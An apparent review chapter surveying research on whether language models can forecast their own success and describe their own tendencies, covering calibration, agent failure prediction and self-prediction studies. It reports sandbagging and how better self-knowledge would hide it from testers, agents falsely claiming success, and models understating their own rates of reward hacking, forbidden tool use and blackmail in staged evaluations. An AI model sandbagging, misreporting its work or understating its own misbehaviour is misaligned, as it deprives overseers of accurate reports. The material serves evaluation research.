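Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested language models' forecasts of their own success in three experiments. In the first, they showed each model 1,140 Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each problem, they asked the model to estimate its chance of solving it in a single attempt, told it not to solve the problem yet, and warned that a later failure would have serious consequences. In a separate conversation, they asked it to write the code.

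Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning because a model that reasons before it answers could solve the problem first and then report the result as a prediction. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model can predict its own success when it has time to think.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at separating the problems they could solve from those they couldn't (measured by AUROC). Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve. Llama and GPT models showed neither trend, but several of them had a higher AUROC than most Claude models. Barkan and colleagues did not check whether a different model could have predicted each model's successes equally well, so the AUROC may partly reflect which problems look hard to anyone.

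### The contract game

The second experiment measured how much bad forecasts reduced a model's profit. The model received nine offers in a row, each to solve one BigCodeBench problem. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. It then learned the result, which stayed in the conversation along with its total profit.

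Barkan and colleagues took 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that none of them had. They listed all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable problems and filled each sequence with problems drawn at random. Since half of the problems offered are solvable, a model that accepts everything breaks even on average, and one that declines everything earns nothing. A model that predicted its success perfectly would earn an average of $4.50 per sequence.

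As on a test that takes off one point for a wrong answer, an offer is worth accepting only if the true chance of success, p, is above 50 per cent. The expected profit from accepting is 2p − 1 dollars. Suppose that each offer is equally likely to be one of two kinds, easier or harder. The figures in this table are invented:

| | True chance | Expected profit if accepted | Calibrated agent | Overconfident agent |
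|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier offer | 80% | $0.60 | States 80%, accepts | States 95%, accepts |
| Harder offer | 20% | −$0.60 | States 20%, declines | States 60%, accepts |
| Expected profit over nine offers | | | $2.70 | $0 |

Both agents rank the offers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, 0.80. But the overconfident agent earns nothing, although its predictions imply earnings of $4.95. If it accepted only offers that it rated above 70 per cent, it would earn $2.70, the same as the other agent, without getting any better at telling easy problems from hard ones.

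Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in much this way. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average forecast fell as low as 50 per cent, even after repeated failures.

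The models' choices were approximately rational given their forecasts. Nearly all of the decisions fitted a simple rule, which was to accept an offer if the stated chance was above some cut-off. The cut-off could depend on how much money the model had. Barkan and colleagues used it to work out how much the model valued each amount. At the cut-off, c, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so if u(w) is the value of having w dollars,

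c × u(w + 1) + (1 − c) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no money has a cut-off of 70 per cent. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3. This model gives a dollar's loss more than twice the weight of a dollar's gain. All the models were cautious in this sense, which is why a small drop in confidence could make them decline many more offers.

Barkan and colleagues take the consistency as a sign that models report the confidence they act on. This is only moderate evidence, because the model had to write its percentage and then its decision in the same reply. It may have chosen the decision to match the number.

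Their results are also relevant to *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its real ability on a test. Suppose a model aims to get exactly 50 of 100 questions right. It tries 50 that it believes it can answer and deliberately answers the rest wrong. If it gets only 35 of the 50 right, its score falls short of the target. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough for testers to notice, but better self-knowledge would remove this clue.

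### Confidence during the work

In the third experiment, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix reported problems in real software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after every call and once more after submitting its work.

Every Claude Sonnet model that Barkan and colleagues tested became more overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks that they went on to solve. It then fell below where it had started as they slowly gained confidence on the tasks they were failing. For several of these models, AUROC recovered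 when they were asked to reflect on the submitted work.

Most of the OpenAI models improved their AUROC as the task progressed, but only four of the ten models ended with a clearly higher AUROC than they had after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Models that reasoned before each step forecast no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked newer models to forecast success on 100 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Solutions in this benchmark change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. One agent did each task, and another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, so the forecasts concern the model's abilities rather than the forecaster's own actions. The forecasting agent could read files but could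 not run or change anything.

It made its estimate under four conditions. Before the work, it saw only the task and the software. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished changes, either by judging whether they were correct or by actively looking for bugs first. Overconfidence here is the average forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points:

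| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the work | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Overconfidence after the work | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Overconfidence after looking for bugs | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

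Seeing the finished work didn't help any of the three models tell successes from failures. All three had a slightly lower AUROC afterwards, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. One task involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success because the solution required an exact setting name that it might not be able to find. After reading the changes, which looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82 per cent, but the changes failed.

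Looking for bugs partly counteracts this. In another task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25 per cent chance; it failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, bug-hunting lowered the forecasts for good and bad solutions by almost the same amount, so the agent became more pessimistic but no better at spotting failures. For the other two models, it lowered the forecasts more for bad solutions, but again the difference could be due to chance.

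Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through the work to 17 per cent at three quarters, the opposite of what happened with the Sonnet models. The drop was about as large for tasks that succeeded as for those that failed. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for its forecasts, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate reviewer shown the partly finished work. This may explain the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

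### Results on newer models

By December 2026 all of these models were well behind the leading ones. The newer results come from other kinds of task, so they can't show directly how much the forecasts have improved.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. It had to choose problems that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. Khaitan and colleagues removed problems that were already solved or not clearly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts implied it would settle about 54 of these. It settled 9, although it had almost three weeks, web access and several copies working in parallel.

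The model was much better at ranking problems by its chance of solving them than at estimating that chance, and its ranking had an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75 per cent or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The gap between its estimates and its results is partly due to how it chose the problems, because anyone who makes rough estimates for many problems and keeps the highest will tend to keep the ones they have overestimated.

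Smaller models can be worse at forecasting their own success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open models to predict their success at tasks done by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 to 24 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Models would make matching predictions like these if they based their forecasts only on how the task looks.

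In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built models to forecast investment returns and estimated the chance that their model would beat a simple benchmark. When they concluded that it would, their average estimate was 59 per cent for Opus, 69 per cent for Sol and 66 per cent for Terra. The forecasting models beat the benchmark 41, 48 and 35 per cent of the time, respectively.

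Overconfidence is no longer universal. In *rTaste* (2026), six agents designed small experiments and forecast whether a particular result would occur. On average, the forecasts were too low for the two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, while they were too high for Muse Spark 1.3 and three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol). A separate model that read only the source paper and the written plans forecast the results about as well as the agents did, so there is no sign that designing an experiment gave an agent useful private information. The forecasts are also partly about the world, since a well-run experiment can have an unexpected result.

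More capable agents don't necessarily report failure more readily. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 tasks that involve operating a computer. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one, qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 but never declared failure, and 64 of its 331 claims of success were false.

### Training an agent to foresee failure

Asking agents for forecasts works poorly, so Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried training them. The main agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and the main live test used ALFWorld, in which an agent carries out household tasks by typing commands. At each step, the agent gave an action and its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each training task. After each attempt, every step earned a reward equal to 1 minus the Brier score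 of the stated confidence. The agent earns the highest average reward by stating its real chance of success. If that chance is 20 per cent, stating 20 per cent earns an average of 0.84, while stating 90 per cent earns 0.35. The full training reward also included terms for succeeding at the task, using the right format, and keeping the confidence from settling on a single extreme value.

Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, which lowered the agent's average confidence from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent. Only about 6 per cent of steps belonged to successful attempts, so much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. But the agent also got better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail, with AUROC in the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. It solved about as many tasks as before.

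Such a result is easy to overestimate, because the number of steps taken already predicts the outcome. Suppose that one attempt succeeds after 5 steps and another fails after 30. A rule that uses no information about the agent except the step number gives each step a lower score than the one before it. Pairing each step of the successful attempt with each step of the failed one gives 150 pairs. The step from the successful attempt has the higher score in 135 pairs and ties in 5, so the AUROC is 137.5/150, or 0.92. The rule gets this high score because only the failed attempt has steps after the fifth.

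In ALFWorld, this rule had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent's confidence. It also scored higher than all four trained versions. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing only the first three steps, which nearly every attempt has. In the example, that leaves 9 pairs, with 3 in the right order, 3 in the wrong order and 3 ties, so the rule's AUROC is 0.5. In ALFWorld, the rule's AUROC over the first three steps was also about 0.50, so the trained agent's early improvement can't come from counting steps.

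The agent may still have learned only which tasks are hard. To test this, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, training did not measurably improve the agent's ability to tell them apart. It had learned to recognize from the start which tasks it would probably fail, but it couldn't tell when a particular attempt was going wrong. In TextWorld, a set of text games, the trained agent got better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts in the first few steps. Hathidara could not establish that the confidence reward was responsible, because training also made the agent state its confidence in the required format more often.

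### When the record is a better guide

A developer can also use the results of earlier attempts to predict whether an agent will succeed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 6,727 attempts by 17 models. Predicting each attempt's outcome from the same model's other attempts at the same task gave an AUROC of 0.89. A program that read only the current attempt reached 0.73, and combining the two gave 0.92. The researchers didn't ask the agents for their own estimates, but these figures are well above the 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found on other tasks.

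An agent's past success rate on a task can't show which attempt will fail. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Predicting from these rates gives an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within each task, because every attempt at a task gets the same forecast.

The record is therefore most useful for deciding which tasks to attempt. In one simulation by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent with a fixed budget solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn. It solved about 167 when the tasks were ranked by another model's success rate and by their cost, though a developer would not normally know the costs in advance. Deciding when to abandon an attempt requires information about that attempt. The researchers estimate that a monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 within each task to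 make stopping early worthwhile, but early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

A record of past outcomes also helps to check an agent's claim that it has finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested ways to detect false claims of success on two sets of tasks. Language models acting as judges never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, partly because they relied on confident closing messages. Simple word-counting programs trained on past outcomes reached 0.83 on one set and 0.95 on the other.

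The record is a poor guide when the task is new or the developer has just changed the model or its tools. The agent may also know something the record doesn't include, such as that the server it needs is down. Even then, a developer can use past outcomes to correct the agent's forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a simple formula to adjust the forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex made after doing the work. It reduced the average gap between forecast and success rate from 42 percentage points to 1. But such a formula leaves the forecasts in the same order, so it can't make the agent better at telling which of its solutions will fail.

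## Predicting its own behaviour

A model can predict whether it will succeed at a task, such as repairing a program. It can also predict choices that have nothing to do with success, such as whether it will drop a correct answer when a user objects, or answer differently if someone adds a sentence to the prompt. Testers can usually find out by running the model. Such predictions would be most useful for situations that are too expensive or dangerous to stage, but testers can't check them there.

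The questions also differ in breadth, from a single prompt ("Would this sentence change your answer?") to a tendency across many conversations ("How often do you give in to users?"). A model can answer one kind well and the other badly.

### A model that predicts itself better than another model can

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own responses to individual prompts. For example, a model continued the unfinished sentence "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, the researchers showed it the same prompt and asked what the second character of its response would be. The correct answer was "i". They also asked whether the next number a model gave would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brought in more money. They asked about a property of the response because a model could produce the response itself by ignoring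 the question and answering the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

At first the models predicted their own behaviour little better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, drawn from six sets of prompts, and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy on the test sets rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

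The model might simply have learned patterns in its record that any reader could learn. To check this, the researchers trained a different model on the same record:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama predicted its own. GPT-4o's accuracy at this task levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

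Two further results are harder to explain by patterns in the record. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. A well-calibrated forecast of the answer's second character would give "a" a probability of 70 per cent and "e" 30 per cent. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they did not show how likely the others were. Even so, training Llama on its own record cut its average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points on a test with animal names. Training it on another model's record cut the error only to 21.3 points.

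In the other experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. This training included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

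Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first work out internally that it would write "Fuji", then pick out the second letter, "u". They did not look inside the models to confirm this, but it would explain why the models failed when the response was long, since a network can't compute a whole story internally before it writes the first word. Even after training, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of a response. If the explanation is right, it also partly answers Lindsey's objection that a model predicts itself well only because it resembles itself more closely than anything else does. The model would be using that resemblance to make its prediction, and whether this counts as introspection depends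 on the definition.

The advantage disappeared on a more practical task, in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would switch answers when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own switches with 74.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent from always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, predicted Llama's switches with 76.5 per cent accuracy.

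### Habits that nobody described to the model

Training can also give a model a new habit, and a tester can then ask whether the model can describe it. As Lindsey summarizes the work, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions, using examples that showed the choices without describing them. When the researchers asked a model to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking".

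Lindsey thinks a model needs privileged access to its own internals to report a tendency to take risks that it learned in training. Binder and colleagues' definition of such access doesn't cover this, because anyone who read the training examples could predict the tendency. They call this kind of inference *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model combines facts from its training data without seeing them in the prompt. Later work by Wang and colleagues supports the view that the report depends on the tendency itself. They trained only a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern added to the model's activations, and the model could still describe its tendency to take risks. Such a vector has little room for a separate fact like "I was trained on risky choices". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also found that a single steering vector was enough,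 but that the ability was specific to each kind of behaviour.

If a self-description depends on the habit, it should change when the habit does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on something narrow, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations. They induced it in GPT-4.1 models and then reversed it with further training. Without seeing any examples of their own behaviour, the misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models rated themselves.

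This is encouraging for anyone who wants to screen models by asking them about themselves. However, a model that has learned to give alarming answers might call itself harmful out of that habit rather than from self-knowledge. Asking it to rate AI assistants in general would help distinguish these explanations, because a model with self-knowledge should rate only itself as worse than before.

### Asking ordinary models about their tendencies

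Blandfort and Pawar put that general question to models with no special training. Their study covers nine evaluations, fifteen ways of predicting the results, and twelve model entries. Six entries are small or medium-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning turned on and off.

Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under different conditions, such as the school and university subjects in the test of whether it gives in to users. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a prediction scores well if it ranks the conditions correctly. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0.

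Random error in the measured rates keeps even a perfect predictor from scoring 1. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the *noise ceiling*. To estimate it, they treat each measured rate as the true one, simulate the whole measurement twice, and correlate the two simulated sets of rates. The ceiling is the square root of this correlation, because both simulated sets contain random error, whereas a perfect prediction would contain none. If the two sets correlate at 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8, and a method that scores 0.24 has reached 30 per cent of it. Blandfort and Pawar leave out cases with a ceiling below about 0.71 and cases with nothing to rank, such as an evaluation in which GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in any test condition.

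The average correlations for nine of the fifteen methods were:

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about capable AI agents in general | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28 (an outside model) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' predictions about themselves) |
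| Other models' measured rates | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.53 (their average) |

The predictions improved with more information but not when the model was asked about itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance. The data make it unlikely that a model has an advantage of more than about 0.03 when it answers about itself. Blandfort and Pawar also scored each model's item-by-item predictions against every model's behaviour. The correlations were similar, at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the others'.

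Models also gained no advantage from reading their own records. In a further experiment, six models each read the records of all six. Their predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.24 when the record was their own and 0.25 when it was another model's.

The remaining six methods scored between 0.09 and 0.30. Asking a model in which of two situations it was more likely to act scored 0.22, with or without the exact items. Asking which of two values it would prioritise scored 0.09. An outside model that read the record as a single block of text scored 0.30. Blandfort and Pawar also had another model write new scenarios, ran the target on them and used the results as the prediction. This method cost the most and scored only 0.14, or 0.11 when that model had seen the real items.

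A tester can calculate the 0.53 only after other models have been run under the same conditions, and a tester who can run those models can usually run the target too. The figure is mainly useful here for showing how much of the behaviour is common to different models.

### Where there was something to know

A failure to show self-knowledge means little where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to one model as

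1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75², or 44 per cent. It is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could explain, because a model might have a stable quirk that it has no way of reporting.

The results for each evaluation show how much this varies:

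| Evaluation | What the testers count | Self-report | Exact items, about itself | Exact items, about AI agents in general | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Correct answers to exam questions | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer it thinks wrong because it earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
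| MASK | Asserting under pressure something it doesn't believe | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| τ² transfer | Handing an airline customer over to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| τ² policy | Making a change that the airline's rules forbid | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
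| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die in staged scenarios | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Models find the same exam subjects hard, so even a score above 0.43 would have been weak evidence of self-knowledge. On the airline rules, other models' behaviour didn't help predict which rules a given model would break, so good predictions would have required knowledge specific to that model. Its predictions reached only 0.11. But that test had just seven conditions per model, and the predictor saw only the start of a conversation that could run to forty steps. A model might know its own habits and still fail to foresee where such a conversation would go. DiscrimEval is a cleaner test, because the model sees everything that determines its decision and roughly three quarters of the reliable variation is specific to the model. Predictions on that test scored 0.26 whether the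 question was about the model itself or about AI agents in general.

The larger models didn't clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allow a fair comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a margin of error too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Stronger models have come out since, so this doesn't settle whether scale helps.

### The flattering bias

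The word "you" does affect the answers, mainly by making them more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate an average of 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when the models could see the exact items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, models that saw only a description rated themselves 7 points higher than AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

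When models predict less misbehaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general, the lower figure can be the more accurate one. From a description alone, models estimated their own rate of reward hacking at only 2 points below the measured rate, while their estimate for AI agents in general was 31 points above it. More often, though, the self-reports were too low. In PropensityBench, every model denied that it would ever use a forbidden tool, which understated the true rate by an average of 42 points.

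Explaining the test more fully made some denials stronger. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75 per cent. When the description stated that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero.

Models that predict their own behaviour poorly might be withholding what they know. Survey researchers get around such reluctance by asking people only how many items on a list apply to them. Two groups get the same list, except that one group's includes the sensitive item, so the difference between their average counts estimates how common the behaviour is without anyone admitting to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on six models, and the resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. This counts against simple reluctance, but they accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic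 misreporting.

The answer "I would not do that" from a model gives a developer little reassurance. If nobody can run the test itself, the developer can measure a similar model or ask how a capable AI agent would behave in exactly that situation. Either method gives predictions that are at least as good as the model's own and usually less flattering.

### Would this edit change your answer?

Forecasts about a single prompt also go wrong without training, even in very strong models. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, give an arithmetic problem along these lines:

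Grace weighs 125 pounds. Alex is 2 pounds lighter than four times her weight. How much do they weigh together?

Alex weighs 4 × 125 − 2 = 498 pounds, so the answer is 623. The researchers then added a note to the end: "(In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb.)" A model that follows the note gets 622. They ran the edited problem ten times on each of three models, and separately showed each model both versions and asked whether its final answer would differ:

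| Model | Answers that changed to 622 | Its forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 | No change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | No change |

Claude's forecast counts as right because most of its answers stayed the same. But all three models made the same forecast for the same reason, that they would trust the arithmetic over the note. That is what a careful solver should do. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini solved the problem, however, they noticed the contradiction and usually decided that the note was there to override the calculation.

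Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake in predicting how it would write code. Asked for a function that finds the largest item in a list, it wrote an explicit loop in two of five attempts. When the researchers also asked for helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", it had predicted that it would use the short built-in function and assign the extra variables, but it wrote a loop in all five attempts.

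These cases come from a benchmark with nine types of question. A model has to predict whether an edit will change its answer, estimate how likely the change is, and identify which of three edits is most likely to cause it and which part of the prompt matters most. It also has to write an edit that would change its answer, predict its full output, estimate how often some feature will appear in its output, estimate its chance of being right, and recall the confidence it gave earlier. The researchers can check the answer to each question by running the model.

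Zeng and colleagues measure skill as the model's score minus that of the best constant answer. Unlike the skill formula used earlier, theirs does not divide the result. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147 out of a maximum of 1. This average is somewhat inflated because the researchers set the constant answer's score at zero for the two free-text tasks, which contribute much of the average.

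They then used reinforcement learning to train three open models, rewarding each for accurate predictions about itself. The training questions came from about 100 other datasets, and average skill improved in all three models. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from −0.007 to 0.070 in its best run, which trained it only to estimate how likely an edit was to change its answer. The same kind of training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.108 to 0.129. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the right answers lowered both models' average skill, and Llama often produced gibberish when the question had an unfamiliar format.

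The gains didn't consistently depend on privileged access. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict each other's behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had done. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. When they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B, however, self-prediction had an advantage on one task. A model's general ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

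### Why the results differ

Differences in training explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Before the models that Binder and colleagues tested were trained to predict themselves, they did so about as poorly as Blandfort and Pawar's results would suggest. Binder and colleagues show that a model can learn to report something about itself, and Blandfort and Pawar's later study shows that ordinary training doesn't teach this.

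Breadth matters as well. Blandfort and Pawar gave four models the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, then tested them on single prompts and on their broad tendencies:

| Model | Accuracy on single prompts, before and after | Correlation of self-report with tendencies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8%, 73.6% | 0.18, 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2%, 70.2% | 0.13, 0.20 |
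| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9%, 64.7% | 0.03, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2%, 71.4% | 0.02, 0.04 |

All four became much better at predicting their response to a particular prompt and hardly any better at describing how they tend to behave. Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about its coming response, so training can teach the model to report it. A tendency, such as giving in more often about law than about physics, exists only in how the weights respond to many prompts, not in the activations for any one of them. One could test this hypothesis by checking whether a simple classifier can read such a tendency from the activations.

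The studies also chose behaviours that differ in how much self-knowledge could help predict them. Binder and colleagues picked prompts on which models give varied answers, such as which animal comes next in a list, so knowing what most models would say is little help. Models agree much more about when to give in to a user, and even Binder and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction there.

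The models that described themselves as risk-seeking or harmful had an easier task in one respect, because training had pushed them a long way in one direction and they only had to say which. Blandfort and Pawar asked ordinary models to rank dozens of conditions by how often they would do something under each. A person may likewise know that they are impatient without being able to say whether they are more impatient in queues or in meetings.

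### When the record goes out of date

If a model doesn't know its own tendencies, a developer could measure them and train the model to report the results. But this training changes the same weights that produce the behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with 80 per cent of a certain kind of statement, and the developer trains it to report "80". If the training also lowers its rate of agreement to 65 per cent, the report is accurate only for the model as it was before training.

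Blandfort and Pawar measured this effect with a tendency called the *acquiescence gap*. Some questions express a given attitude through the answer "yes" and others through "no". The gap is how much more often the model expresses the attitude when the answer that does so is "yes". After fine-tuning models on their own measured rates, the researchers measured their behaviour again and compared the models' predictions with both sets of results:

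| Model | Correlation with own behaviour before training | Correlation after training, with the new behaviour | Correlation after training, with the old record | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

Gemma's behaviour hardly changed during training, so the old record of it was still accurate. Qwen's predictions matched its behaviour before training better than its behaviour afterwards, so a tester who used the old record would have overrated its self-knowledge. Llama's behaviour changed the most, and a tester who used the old record would have underrated its self-knowledge. A tester therefore has to measure the behaviour again after training. A developer can also repeat the cycle of measuring and training, but the behaviour will stabilise only if each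 round changes it less than the one before.

The size of the problem depends on the training. Zeng and colleagues mostly used labels measured before training, because they expected the behaviour to change little. When they tried updating the labels during training, the results did not improve. They still scored the finished models against newly measured behaviour.

Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After Gemma learned from its own record, the correlation between its self-report and its behaviour on DiscrimEval rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them. Blandfort and Pawar count only the difference, 0.29, as a gain in self-knowledge. The same correction removed essentially all of the improvement in a Llama model trained to predict single responses.

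A developer can avoid changing the weights by keeping a record of the model's measured behaviour in a file that the model reads when asked about it. The model can then answer accurately about itself without any introspection, as long as someone measures its behaviour again after every update.

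## Reporting its own intentions and reasons

A model can learn how it has tended to act from a file of its measured behaviour. A system can also store what it is going to do next. If it acts by reading that store, its reports about its plans will be right because the reports and the actions come from the same stored plan.

### Intentions stored as items

McCarthy made intentions a separate part of the self-model, and since the 1980s programmers have built agents that store them as explicit data. This design, called *belief-desire-intention* (BDI), draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is a commitment. Someone who intends to catch the 9.15 train stops considering whether to travel and starts working out how to get to the station. Anand Rao, Michael Georgeff and other computer scientists turned this idea into working programs.

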